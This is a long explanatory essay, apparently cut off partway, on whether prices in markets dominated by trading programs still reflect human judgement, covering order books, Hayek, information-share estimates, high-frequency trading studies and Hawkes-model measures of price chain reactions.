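# Whether machine-dominated markets still produce prices that people can interpret and steer

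## What are market prices for, and what would it mean for people to read and steer them?

A financial market is an arrangement for trading claims on future payments, such as shares, which entitle their owner to part of a company's profits, and bonds, which are loans that can change hands. Most trading is between investors. When one pension fund sells Microsoft shares to another, Microsoft receives nothing, because a company raises money from shares only when it issues new ones. But trading between investors produces a public price that people well outside finance use.

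Computer programs now place most of the orders in large markets, and many of them react to one another faster than a person can notice. Do the resulting prices still reflect human judgments about value, and can people understand and influence them? The answers depend partly on what prices are supposed to do, which is easier to see once we know how a price forms.

### How an order book produces a price

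Most large exchanges keep an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A trader can send a market order, which trades at once at the best available price, or a limit order, which offers to trade at a stated price or better and may wait in the book. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask. The gap between them is the spread, and researchers often treat their midpoint as the price.

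Here is a small order book. Its prices come from an example in *Limit Order Books*, a survey by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010). The share numbers are illustrative.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $1.55 | 400 |
| Sell | $1.54 | 200 |
| Sell | $1.53 (ask) | 300 |
| Buy | $1.50 (bid) | 200 |
| Buy | $1.49 | 100 |
| Buy | $1.48 | 300 |

The midpoint is $1.515. A market order to buy 500 shares arrives. The exchange's matching program fills it from the cheapest offer upwards, with 300 shares at $1.53 and then 200 at $1.54, so the buyer pays $1.534 a share on average. The ask is now $1.55, the lowest remaining offer, and the midpoint has risen by one cent to $1.525.

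Prices can also move without a trade. In the original book, a new limit order to buy at $1.51 would lift the midpoint to $1.52, and so would the sellers at $1.53 cancelling their orders. A single order can both trade and set a new bid. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) describes an order to buy 2,000 Microsoft shares at up to $24.08. Of these, 1,700 trade immediately at the sellers' prices, and the other 300 wait in the book as the new bid. When several orders wait at the same price, the oldest trades first, which is one reason speed is worth money. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) builds this rule into its model of an exchange.

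The order book doesn't record why anyone sent an order. The midpoint rises by a cent whether the buyer of the 500 shares studied the company for a year or runs an index fund that received deposits that morning.

How far the ask rises depends on liquidity, the ease of trading a given amount without moving the price much. With 5,000 shares on offer at $1.53, the same order would have left the ask where it was. Much of the liquidity comes from market makers, traders who keep offers on both sides of the book and hope to earn the spread. Their main risk is trading with someone who knows more than they do. If the buyer of the 500 shares has good reason to expect higher profits, the market maker has just sold too cheaply, so market makers tend to raise their quotes after a run of buying. In this way, a buyer's knowledge gets into the quotes without the buyer disclosing it. Economists use the term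 price discovery for the process by which orders bring new information about value into a price. "Value" here means fundamental value, what an asset is worth given the cash it will pay its owner, as opposed to what it trades for. Nobody can observe fundamental value directly, so it is hard to check prices against it.

### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of what prices are good for, as part of an argument against central planning. An economy needs to put its resources to good use, but the knowledge this requires is scattered. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone in a week. Hayek thought no planning board could collect such knowledge, because it concerns particular places and moments and is lost once someone turns it into statistics.

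His example of the alternative is tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply fails, its price rises. Its users economise and turn to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Hardly any of the people who adjust know what started it. They do not even need to know whether demand rose or supply fell, and Hayek adds that "it is very significant that it does not matter". SFI Press' *Friedrich Hayek’s Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motive to act on it.

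On Hayek's account, most people never understood or controlled prices, even before programs traded. He considered it an achievement of the price system that it could "dispense with the need of conscious control". But his argument requires that knowledge enter prices somehow, and in 1945 it entered through people, each acting on what they happened to know. Whether knowledge still enters prices when a program generates the order is an empirical question that his essay cannot answer.

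Economists also disagree about how to judge such a system. In 2017, Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi shared Hayek's doubts about equilibrium theory but disagreed with his general policy stance. A reply in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2017) argues that critics who point to market failure misread Hayek, who valued markets much more for discovering knowledge and adapting over time than for allocating resources ideally at any one moment. That seems the right reading of him. It also suggests a sensible standard for fast markets, by which a price that is wrong for half a second is a smaller failure than one that is wrong for a year.

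### What people do with share prices

When tin becomes expensive, its users cut back. Shares have no equivalent users, so share prices are useful only if someone acts on them. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, review the evidence that people do.

Managers learn from prices. When a company announces an acquisition and its own share price drops, its managers may conclude that outside investors have seen a problem that the managers and their bankers missed. A 1991 study found no sign that managers respond this way, but a larger study from 2005 found that companies were much more likely to cancel a deal after a bad market reaction, at least when the deal was still reversible and outsiders could plausibly know something useful.

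Boards also tie executives' pay to the share price, because they believe it contains information about the company's value. If the price mostly moved at random, a manager would gain little by working to improve the business. Share prices also affect lending, because credit-rating agencies take them into account and their ratings affect how easily a company can borrow. Bank supervisors watch bank shares closely. VoxChina's *The Real Effects of the Chinese Stock Market* reports that listed Chinese firms use their share prices to guide investment and to obtain outside finance.

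It is less clear how much all this matters. A 1990 study by Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that share returns explained little about company investment that cash flow and sales did not already explain, and concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply by comparing prices to a pilot's instruments. On most flights the instruments show nothing the pilot could not see through the window, so a statistical study would find them nearly useless, yet they occasionally prevent a crash. The reply shows that the 1990 result is compatible with a large effect, but does not show that there is one.

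Better evidence comes from Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (which shares its main title and two authors with the review). They studied the share sales that mutual funds have to make when savers withdraw money. These sales push prices down for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. A fall in valuation as large as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles raised a company's chance of becoming a takeover target by seven percentage points, when the usual chance was about 6%. So prices affect what happens to companies even when the prices are wrong.

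### Anchored, readable, steerable

The question of whether people can still interpret and steer prices involves three properties, and a price can have some without the others. A price is *anchored* if it tracks what the asset will yield. It is *readable* if people can say why it moved. It is *steerable* if people can change or stop the process that produces it and set the goals that process serves.

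Anchoring is the easiest of these to measure. *Have financial markets become more informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2016) tests how well share prices predict companies' earnings up to five years later, which it calls price informativeness. But Bond and colleagues distinguish prices that forecast a company's value from prices that reveal something its managers can use, and a price can do one without the other. If nobody researches a possible new factory and the company therefore never builds it, a share price that correctly reflects the absence of a factory is an accurate forecast, but it doesn't help the managers decide whether to build. If a share price instead falls on news of a foolish merger, and the managers respond by dropping the merger, the price recovers. The low price was useful to the managers, but it turned out to be a poor forecast because they acted on it.

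In Hayek's tin example, the price is anchored but barely readable or steerable. It moves in the right direction, but nobody directs it, and perhaps a handful of people know the cause. Since those few do know, readability is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is asking and when. A tin buyer who cared enough could probably find out about the closed mine. The situation would be different if even the most determined investigator, with every record available, could not find the cause.

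The forced sales by mutual funds were readable without being anchored. Researchers can trace the fall in price to savers' withdrawals, so there is a clear answer to why it happened, and the answer has nothing to do with what the companies will earn. Nobody was steering either; each saver simply wanted the money. (The shareholders who sold to bidders at low prices probably could not tell at the time what had caused the fall, which is part of why it mattered.)

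*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), which sets rules for firms that trade by program, requires an emergency control that provides steering alone. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and must know which program, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each one. Traders call such a control a kill switch. The person who uses it does not need to understand why the program was sending those orders, and the price may be no closer to fundamental value after they are cancelled. A kill switch also provides only half of what "steerable" means here, because it lets people stop a process but not set its goals.

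Too much steering can make prices less useful. A government that fixes the price of tin controls it completely, and everyone knows why the price is what it is, but the price no longer rises when a mine closes, so users have no reason to economise. As Hayek says, prices do their job less well as they become more rigid. Softer interventions can have a similar effect. If investors know that a regulator will rescue any bank whose shares fall far enough, the shares will fall less, and the regulator will lose the warning it was relying on. The steering worth having is therefore mostly the power to set the rules of trading, decide what the programs are for and halt them, rather than the power to set individual prices.

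### Programs that execute and programs that decide

How much any of this changes when machines trade depends on which part of the work they have taken over, which the usual terms don't distinguish. Algorithmic trading is trading in which a program decides when, where and how to place orders, whether or not a person chose what to buy. The legal definition is about as broad. The British financial regulator's glossary entry, the FCA's *algorithmic trading*, covers any trading in which a program sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention, but excludes systems that only pass orders along. In February 2026, the European Union's markets regulator published guidance that interprets the EU definition broadly (ESMA, 2026). According to a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*,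 even basic automated order processing may count, including when a person has to approve each order before it goes out.

Algorithmic trading includes both programs that carry out a person's investment decision and programs that choose the investments themselves. Suppose a pension fund manager reads a company's accounts and decides to buy a million of its shares. One large market order would use up the offers in the book and push the price against the fund, as the 500-share order did above, so the manager uses a program that splits it into thousands of small orders over the day. At another fund, a program scans hundreds of companies, picks the shares and buys them.

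The European Commission's regulation distinguishes order execution algorithms, which carry out decisions already taken, from investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell. Its testing rules don't apply to a program that only picks investments and leaves people to place the orders, so a fund could in principle hand over all its judgment about value to such a program and still trade by hand.

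High-frequency traders (HFTs), firms that trade for themselves with very fast programs and hold positions briefly, automate both parts. *Algorithmic trading*, a page by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes systems that analyse market data at very high speed and then send or revise many orders within a very short time. No person considers the individual trades, but people write or commission the programs, and the European regulation requires firms to set limits beforehand on the value of orders, the size of positions and the number of assets and venues involved.

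The line between execution and decision is somewhat blurred. The pension fund's program doesn't decide whether the fund buys, but it chooses the moment and price of each small order. It may therefore affect the price more than the manager does over a few seconds, though the manager's decision probably matters far more over a month. For the same reason, the proportion of trading that counts as algorithmic is a poor guide to how much human judgment has left the market. A group's estimated information share, the fraction of lasting price changes that a statistical model attributes to it, also doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the trades. Regulators may be better able to tell than outsiders, because firms in the EU have to report which person or algorithm was responsible for the investment decision and which for the execution, according to a practitioner's blog post, Finextra's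 *Don’t be fooled by statistics*.

In the ecology reading of machine-dominated markets, programs respond mainly to one another, and prices result from interactions that nobody designed and that people can't follow or correct in time. In the tool reading, programs serve their principals (the people and institutions whose money is at stake) as human brokers and dealers used to, but faster and more cheaply, and prices still depend on what those principals want to own and what they think it is worth.

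## How much of price formation do machines carry out?

Which of these readings fits better depends partly on how much price movement comes from programs' orders. Economists estimate information shares rather than count orders, because most orders never trade and many price movements vanish within seconds. How researchers calculate those shares determines whether a claim such as "HFTs account for half of price discovery" is about whose judgment prices reflect.

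### Lasting and passing price changes

In the order book shown earlier, a purchase of 500 shares raised the midpoint by one cent. If the buyer was an index fund investing new deposits, sellers will probably post new offers at $1.53 before long, and the midpoint will fall back. If the buyer had good reason to expect higher profits, the midpoint is more likely to stay up, and it may keep rising as other traders reach the same conclusion. A single trade isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but thousands of trades can show whether one group's purchases tend to precede more lasting rises than another's.

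The usual way to write this is

$$p_t = m_t + s_t$$

where *p* is the midpoint (in logarithms) at time *t*, *m* is its lasting part and *s* its passing part. The lasting part follows a random walk, which means that its past changes don't help anyone predict the next one. The passing part, or pricing error, tends back towards zero. Nobody observes the two parts separately. The economist Joel Hasbrouck published a way to estimate what different orders contribute to the lasting part in 1991, and Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes (2020), in *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market*, use a version that works roughly as follows:

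1. For each short interval, record the change in the midpoint and each group's net buying through market orders (purchases minus sales).
2. Fit equations that predict each of these quantities from the recent values of all of them. Whatever the equations fail to predict is a surprise.
3. Put a surprise purchase by one group into the fitted equations and add up the price changes they predict from then on. Any rise that later reverses cancels out of the sum, so the total is the lasting effect.
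4. Scale this effect to a surprise of typical size for that group (one standard deviation). Call the result *c*.

Only surprises count, because if other traders could see a purchase coming, the price had probably moved already. The information share of group *i* is then

$$\text{IS}_i = \frac{c_i^2}{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_k^2}$$

Suppose the only traders are a pension fund and an HFT firm. When the fund unexpectedly buys €1 million, the price rises by 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent), of which 0.1 soon fades, leaving a lasting effect of 0.2 basis points per million. The fund's typical surprise is 10 million, so its *c* is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The firm's surprises are just as large but have half the lasting effect, so its *c* is 1. The fund's information share is 4/(4+1), or 80%, and the firm's is 20%. The method squares each *c* because it divides up the variance of the lasting part.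 Squaring makes differences between groups look large, and here the fund has twice the firm's effect but four times its share. If the fund's surprises shrank to 5 million, its *c* would fall to 1 and the two would have 50% each, although each euro the fund spent would be as informative as before.

Some lasting price changes don't follow anyone's market order, as when market makers move their quotes after a central bank announcement. These price surprises also go into the sum. If their typical lasting effect were 2 basis points, the fund's share would drop from 80% to 44% and the firm's to 11%, and the other 44% would belong to neither.

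"Lasting" here means only that the price change doesn't reverse within the period the equations can capture, typically seconds or minutes. The forced sales by mutual funds described earlier can hold a share price down for much longer, so they would count as information, even though they had nothing to do with the companies' prospects. An information share can show who moved a price, but it isn't evidence that the price moved towards fundamental value.

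### Why the answer depends on the clock

The method has trouble separating two groups' contributions when their surprises fall in the same interval. If the HFT firm buys a few milliseconds after the fund because its program detected the fund's order, data recorded once a second won't show which bought first. Researchers then usually calculate the shares twice, first crediting the fund with everything the two surprises have in common and then crediting the firm. If the surprises in the two-trader example had a correlation of 0.9, the fund's share would be 98% in the first calculation and 9% in the second.

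A faster clock can narrow this range enormously, as Hasbrouck (2017), in *Price Discovery in High Resolution*, showed with data on IBM and Nvidia shares from October and November 2016. He made three comparisons, each at intervals from one second down to ten microseconds (hundred-thousandths of a second). These are the lowest and highest possible information shares for IBM on 3 October 2016:

| Interval | Exchanges' direct data feeds (against the public tape) | Listing exchange's quotes (against other exchanges') | All quotes (against trades) |
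|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0–100% | 14–93% | 39–98% |
| 10 milliseconds | 14–100% | 30–79% | 53–92% |
| 1 millisecond | 83–100% | 44–67% | 57–79% |
| 10 microseconds | 99.9% | 53% | 58–64% |

The first comparison is useless at one second and almost exact at ten microseconds. The public tape collects the same quotes that the exchanges send to their direct subscribers, but typically records them about half a millisecond later. The direct feeds are credited with 99.9% because they are slightly earlier, so the figure correctly identifies which source moved first but not where the news came from.

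The second comparison also narrows to a single figure, but it varies from day to day. On 3 October, the New York Stock Exchange, where IBM has its main listing, handled only about a fifth of the trading in IBM but had 53% of the information share. Its information share averaged about 40% over thirty trading days.

In the third comparison, a gap remains even at ten microseconds. The gap is partly mechanical, because a market order that uses up the best offers changes the quote in the same instant, as the 500-share purchase did, so no clock can separate the two events.

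### HFTs in the share market

Hasbrouck's data don't identify the traders, but exchanges and regulators can, and they sometimes share labelled data with researchers. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) uses records of trades on the Nasdaq exchange in 120 US shares during 2008 and 2009, in which Nasdaq had marked the trades that involved any of 26 HFT firms. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading volume in the largest companies and 18% in the smallest.

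The study uses a different model from Hasbrouck's. It splits prices into lasting and temporary parts second by second and relates each part to HFTs' net buying. In the largest companies, $10,000 of unexpected HFT buying was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points. HFTs also tended to buy when the price was temporarily too low and sell when it was temporarily too high, which would shrink pricing errors. Both patterns held on the most volatile tenth of days.

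These results came from HFTs' market orders. After HFTs' limit orders traded, the price tended to move against the HFTs, as expected for a market maker who sometimes deals with better-informed traders.

Some other traders were informed too. Their market orders also anticipated lasting price changes, and predicted prices eight or nine seconds ahead, compared with three or four seconds for HFTs' orders. Every purchase is also a sale, so if HFTs as a group buy before lasting rises, all other traders as a group must be selling to them, even if some of those sellers are informed. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that if HFTs' information would have become public a few seconds later anyway, the benefit to society may be small or even negative. The labels are also imperfect. Nasdaq couldn't separate out the HFT desks inside large banks such as Goldman Sachs, so those desks' trades count as other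 traders'.

The same three economists later used Canadian regulatory data to study limit orders that never trade. According to a later working paper, *Intraday return predictability, informed limit orders and algorithmic trading*, their 2015 draft covered fifteen Canadian shares from October 2012 to June 2013. In the published version, *Price Discovery without Trading*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2019) attribute roughly 30% of price discovery to HFTs' limit orders and roughly 15% to other traders'. A single HFT market order was more informative on average, but other traders sent about three times as many market orders, so theirs contributed more in total.

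HFTs' limit orders lose out to better-informed traders in the first study but lead the market in the second because the two datasets include different orders. The only limit orders in the Nasdaq records are those that traded, which make up about 5% of all limit orders. Suppose an HFT program responds to a rise in a related price by raising its bid for the share in the earlier example from $1.50 to $1.51. If the share then climbs to $1.54, probably nobody will sell at $1.51. The bid never trades, yet it moved the midpoint in the right direction before anything else did. If the program is wrong, someone will gladly sell to it. The limit orders that trade are therefore disproportionately the ones their owners regret.

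In the published Canadian study, HFTs' limit orders contributed roughly 30% of price discovery, more than twice as much as their market orders, so HFTs' total share was less than about 45%. An earlier abstract, on an Imperial College London event page, attributes 60–80% of price discovery to HFTs, which the published numbers don't support. It also states that HFTs react more to other traders than other traders react to them. The published abstract contains neither claim, and the one about who reacts to whom needs evidence from elsewhere. The published abstract does report that limit orders contribute less to price discovery when prices are volatile, because HFTs change their behaviour.

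### The disappearing keyboard trader

The longest record of the change from people to programs comes from the currency market. EBS is an electronic platform on which banks and other large firms trade currencies with one another, and Chaboud and colleagues studied its records from 2008 to 2017. For every trade, the records show whether each side was a person at a keyboard (a manual trader), a bank's program, or a firm other than a bank, which in nearly all cases meant an HFT. For trading in euros against dollars, they found approximately the following:

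| | 2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Information share of all market orders | 50% | 20% |
| Information share of manual traders' market orders | 30% | near zero |
| Information share of all limit orders | 25% | 50% |
| Volume in which a manual trader sent the market order | 65% | 15% |
| Volume in which a manual trader had placed the limit order | 70% | 25% |

Prices also settled faster after a market order. In 2008 the price took about five events (trades or changes in the best quotes) to get close to its new level, and within about three years it took one. The platform's rules for slowing down fast traders had little or no visible effect on any of this.

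The second row covers only market orders, and by 2017 limit orders mattered more than twice as much, so the row doesn't show that people had stopped setting the euro's price. The records show who placed a limit order only if it traded, and Chaboud and colleagues say that they cannot divide the limit orders' share among the three groups. About half of price discovery in 2017 therefore can't be attributed to any group. Manual traders placed the limit orders behind a quarter of that year's volume. Their quotes were slower than the programs', so they probably accounted for less than a quarter of the limit orders' contribution, but there is no reason to assume they contributed nothing.

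Over these years, banks increasingly used execution programs for institutional investors' large trades, which dealers had previously entered by hand. According to Chaboud and colleagues, this left manual traders with mainly less-informed business, such as routine corporate transactions. If so, much of the fall from 30% to near zero reflects a change in how investors' orders were entered, while the views behind those orders still came from the investors. A pension fund's view of the euro, for example, reached the market through a dealer in 2008 and through a bank's program in 2017.

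This explanation is plausible, but if informed orders had simply moved from keyboards to bank programs, the information share of the programs' market orders should have risen, and it hardly changed. Either of two developments could have produced the same table. The programs may now place many of the investors' orders as limit orders, which can't be traced in the records. Bank programs' share of the limit orders that traded did rise, from about 15% of volume to almost 40%. Or market makers' programs may have become better at moving their quotes before the investors' orders could trade.

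The estimates assume that the three groups' market orders don't affect one another within the same interval, which was a quarter of a second until August 2009 and a tenth of a second from then on. An HFT program can react to another trader's order well within a tenth of a second, and the method would then treat its reaction as an independent surprise.

Currency records from Refinitiv, a rival platform to EBS, have the labels that EBS lacks. *HFTs and Dealer Banks* (Huang, O'Neill and colleagues, 2023) used every Refinitiv order for the pound and the Australian dollar against the US dollar from October 2012 to June 2015, including orders that never traded. HFTs' quotes alone contributed more than half of price discovery. Individual trades, however, moved prices more when they came from dealer banks. A dealer's trade in pounds had a lasting effect of 0.31 basis points on average, compared with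 0.25 for an HFT's trade. For limit orders that improved on the best price, the effect was larger for HFTs, at 0.28 basis points compared with 0.23 for dealers.

Huang and colleagues conclude that HFTs mostly bring public information into prices, such as a change in the price of currency futures (contracts to exchange currency at a later date), while dealers' trades carry more private information. They can't tell whether the dealers worked out that information themselves or got it from clients. They also note that "private information" in this literature can simply mean someone's own analysis of published figures. Such analysis is fairly close to what people ordinarily mean by a judgment about value, and it seems to have entered prices more through the trades of dealers, the slower group.

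### Fast quotes and slow decisions

Suppose a fund manager decides the pound is too cheap and buys pound futures in Chicago, pushing up the futures price. A few milliseconds later, an HFT program in London raises its bid for pounds, and the dealers' quotes follow. Because the HFT's quote came first in the London records, the price move is attributed to the HFT, even though it began with a decision the manager may have spent weeks on. The same problem arises with the direct feeds and the public tape, except that here the slower party is the one whose analysis moved the price. Since HFTs' advantage seems to lie mainly in public information, cases like this may be common. But sometimes the public information is a new inflation figure, and the program really was the first to act on it.

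The fund's own orders don't solve the problem either, at least when it trades slowly. Chaboud and colleagues' equations relate each event to the previous fifty, which span about half a minute of trading. If the fund's program buys steadily from morning until evening, the equations can't link its purchases at three o'clock to a decision made at nine, so the purchases appear as many small surprises with no common cause.

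*Order Exposure in High Frequency Markets* (Chakrabarty, Hendershott and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that agency programs, which trade on behalf of clients, place more informed orders than high-frequency traders (HFTs). Agency programs hide orders from other traders to conceal the information behind them, while HFTs do so to reduce competition from other liquidity providers. This is what we would expect if programs are mainly tools for carrying out investors' decisions.

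It isn't conclusive, because the client may be a fund whose own program chose the trade. The opposite error is also possible, since a manual trader on EBS in 2008 could have typed in an order that a computer model had recommended. The labels in all these records show only how an order reached the market or what kind of firm sent it.

The estimates are a more informative measure of who carries out price formation. HFTs contributed between 30% and 45% of price discovery in the Canadian shares, and over half in the two currency pairs on Refinitiv. Bank and agency programs add to the machines' share. But none of the studies that estimate the share of HFTs or manual traders uses data from after 2017, and the Canadian figures are from 2012 and 2013. Manual trading seems very unlikely to have recovered since then, so the direction of the change is a safer guide to markets in 2026 than the percentages.

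## Do trading programs respond to news about value or to one another?

An information share shows whose orders came before a lasting price change, but not what those orders responded to. A program may raise its bid for a stock because the company has reported higher profits, or because another program raised its bid a millisecond earlier. The ecology reading holds only if programs react mainly to one another. But traders watched one another long before they had programs, so evidence that prices in automated markets often move without news isn't enough to establish that reading.

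### Prices that moved without news before automation

In 1981, when people still did nearly all trading by hand, the economist Robert Shiller compared about a century of US share prices with the dividends companies later paid. A sensible forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, because it leaves out whatever nobody could foresee. Share prices should therefore vary less than the values that later dividends justified. According to Wehrli and Sornette (2022), in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, Shiller found that they varied five to thirteen times too much. Economists call this excess volatility, where volatility means the typical size of price changes. They still argue about what it means, partly because the return investors demand for holding shares may change over time, which would move prices without any news about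 dividends.

*Agentic Finance* (2026) repeats Shiller's comparison with newer data and also finds excess volatility. Automation doesn't seem to have made it worse. Wehrli and Sornette cite a reappraisal suggesting that the excess may be about a third lower in recent data.

In 1989, David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that large daily moves in the share market often came on days with no identifiable major news (recounted in Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2021, *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*). One possible reason is that some people, with or without a computer, buy shares simply because they have been rising. *Revisiting the excess volatility puzzle through the lens of the Chiarella model* (2026) models markets as a contest between such trend followers and traders who compare prices with value, and finds the most trend following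 in share indices.

### Matching jumps to headlines

*Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) compared US share prices between 2004 and 2006 with the Dow Jones news feed, minute by minute. It counted a one-minute price change as a jump if it was more than four times the average over a two-hour period. The 163 shares with complete records each jumped seven or eight times a day but had news only about once every three days. With the threshold doubled, a share still jumped every day and a half. Most news also had little effect, since the chance of a jump only doubled in the two minutes after a headline.

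News about the whole economy might not name any company, so Joulin and colleagues also treated every minute in which many shares jumped together as if it contained news. Such minutes accounted for at most 21% of individual jumps. Unusually large trades didn't explain the jumps either. They guess that market makers sometimes withdraw their offers after ordinary fluctuations in trading, leaving so few shares in the order book that a modest order moves the price a long way.

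Marcaccioli and colleagues used a higher threshold for jumps, which the average share passed about 0.7 times a day, and applied it to 300 shares on the New York Stock Exchange from 2015 to 2019. They grouped jumps that came close together and dropped the groups in which more than 30 shares jumped at once, since news about the economy could have caused those. Of the remaining 106,680 groups, only 1,073, or 1%, began close to news about the company, partly because companies publish most of their major news when the exchange is closed.

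A missing headline is weak evidence that nothing happened, so Marcaccioli and colleagues also looked at the shape of each disturbance. If a surprise from outside hits the market, volatility should leap and then fade. If traders are reacting to one another's trades, it should build up beforehand. On average, this is what the data showed. Before jumps near news there was hardly any build-up, while before the others volatility began to rise as much as 75 minutes earlier. It also faded at different speeds. The extra volatility *t* minutes after the shock was roughly proportional to

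$$t^{-0.68} \text{ (near news)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t^{-0.40} \text{ (no news)}$$

After an hour, about 6% of the extra volatility present at one minute remained in the first case and 19% in the second. Single jumps are much noisier than averages. Given only the shapes of one jump near news and one without, a classifier could tell which was which about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

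Later work makes the split between outside and self-made jumps look less clear. In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) examined 37,452 jumps in 301 US shares from 2015 to 2022. Only 4.3% came within three minutes of news, yet about half had the shape of an outside shock. News that the feeds miss must explain some of this gap. For example, 248 shares jumped at 14:13 on 24 September 2019, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which was not news about any of the companies. News can also cause jumps that look self-made, because trading may build up before a scheduled or leaked announcement. Even so, Aubrun and colleagues found that in many of the minutes when many shares jumped together, the shares' price changes before and after the jump were unrelated to one another. They take this as a sign that the jumps spread from share to share, since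 a common cause should have moved the shares in similar ways.

Other researchers find a closer link to news. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies in which jumps tend to follow shortly after new information. The studies probably disagree partly because they define jumps and news differently. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud of the investment firm Capital Fund Management co-wrote all three studies that found few jumps near headlines, so they are not fully independent. The share of jumps with an outside cause could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to about half. None of these studies shows whether people or programs caused the rest.

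### Counting chain reactions

Most price changes are far too small to count as jumps, and nobody could match them all to headlines. Researchers instead estimate from their timing how many were reactions to earlier ones. The usual tool is the Hawkes model, which the statistician Alan Hawkes published in 1971 and which seismologists use to describe aftershocks. In a market, an "event" is usually any change in the midpoint. The model gives the rate at which events are expected at time *t*:

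$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

Here *μ* is the background rate, at which events arrive from outside, and the *t<sub>i</sub>* are the times of past events. The kernel *φ* describes how much each past event raises the rate after a given delay. Adding up *φ* over all delays gives the branching ratio *n*, the average number of events that one event directly triggers.

Suppose *n* is 0.7. Then 100 outside events directly trigger 70 more, those 70 trigger 49, those trigger about 34, and so on. The total is

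$$100 \times (1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots) = \frac{100}{1 - 0.7} \approx 333$$

So each outside event leads to about 3.3 events, including itself, and 70% of all events are reactions to earlier ones. The total rises steeply as *n* approaches one, reaching 10 events per outside event at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At exactly one, which physicists call the critical value, activity could in principle sustain itself without outside events.

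Filimonov and Sornette's *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) fitted this model to the E-mini S&P 500 future, a heavily traded contract on the level of the US share market. They estimated a ratio of about 0.3 in 1998–2000, 0.6 by late 2002 and 0.7 to 0.8 from 2007 to 2010, and they linked the rise to the spread of algorithmic trading. The timing only partly supports that link. The ratio doubled between 2000 and 2002, when by their account high-frequency traders sent less than a tenth of orders in US shares. By 2009, industry estimates put high-frequency trading at over 60% of US markets, but the ratio had risen by only another 0.1 to 0.2.

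Filimonov and Sornette's ratio seems to measure something real over short periods. The futures contract fell by similar amounts on 27 April 2010, after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, and in the "flash crash" of 6 May, which followed a large sell order. The ratio stayed in its normal range on 27 April but reached 0.95 on 6 May.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same futures contract and found no rise. Their ratio was close to one throughout 1998–2011. They used a kernel that fades slowly and fitted it to two months of data at a time, whereas Filimonov and Sornette had used one that fades quickly and fitted it to windows of at most 30 minutes. To see whether this could explain the difference, they simulated markets in which the ratio was always one and only the speed of reactions increased. When they applied Filimonov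 and Sornette's method to these simulations, it wrongly showed a ratio well below one that rose over the years. In 1998, many reactions came too late to fall within a 30-minute window, but more fell inside it as traders became faster. On this account, machines made the chain reactions faster but not larger.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long windows create a worse problem. If the model's background rate can't follow changes between quiet and busy days, the fit wrongly attributes the extra events on busy days to chain reactions. They simulated trading in which every event was independent, so that the true ratio was zero, but matched each day's number of events to the real data. The fitted ratio stayed around one for most of 1998–2012. When they joined two simulated periods, each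 with a true ratio of 0.5 but with background rates that differed by 40%, the fitted ratio was 0.9. The usual checks of how well the model fits did not reveal the error, and they warned that fitting the model to market data is hazardous.

The obvious remedy is to let the background rate vary. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that holding it constant matters little in windows of up to two hours but can add as much as 0.3 to the estimated ratio when windows span days. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, strongly rejected a ratio of one. With a flexible background, Wehrli and Sornette estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the E-mini in 2019 and 0.6 for the euro against the dollar in 2016. However, a background that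 follows activity too closely absorbs real chain reactions and pushes the estimated ratio towards zero. These researchers used a statistical criterion to choose its flexibility, which seems better than assuming that every day follows the same pattern.

A ratio of one therefore looks too high. The evidence that automation raised the ratio is also weak, since much of the early rise could reflect faster reactions, and the 2019 figure is about the same as the figures for 2007–2010. The best hint of a link to programs is that Wehrli and colleagues found higher ratios at times of day when they suppose automated decisions dominate and news is scarce. Their data don't show who traded, so they could not directly check whether programs dominated at those times.

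### What counts as a reaction

Even a ratio of 0.8 would not mean that 80% of price movement has nothing to do with value. The standard model uses only the times of price changes and ignores their size, their direction and who caused them. Suppose the pension fund from the earlier example buys a million shares through an execution program. Each small purchase that raises the price is likely to be followed soon by another, so the model counts most of these price changes as reactions to earlier ones, although they all result from one manager's decision. Filimonov and Sornette list this practice, called order splitting, among the things their ratio captures.

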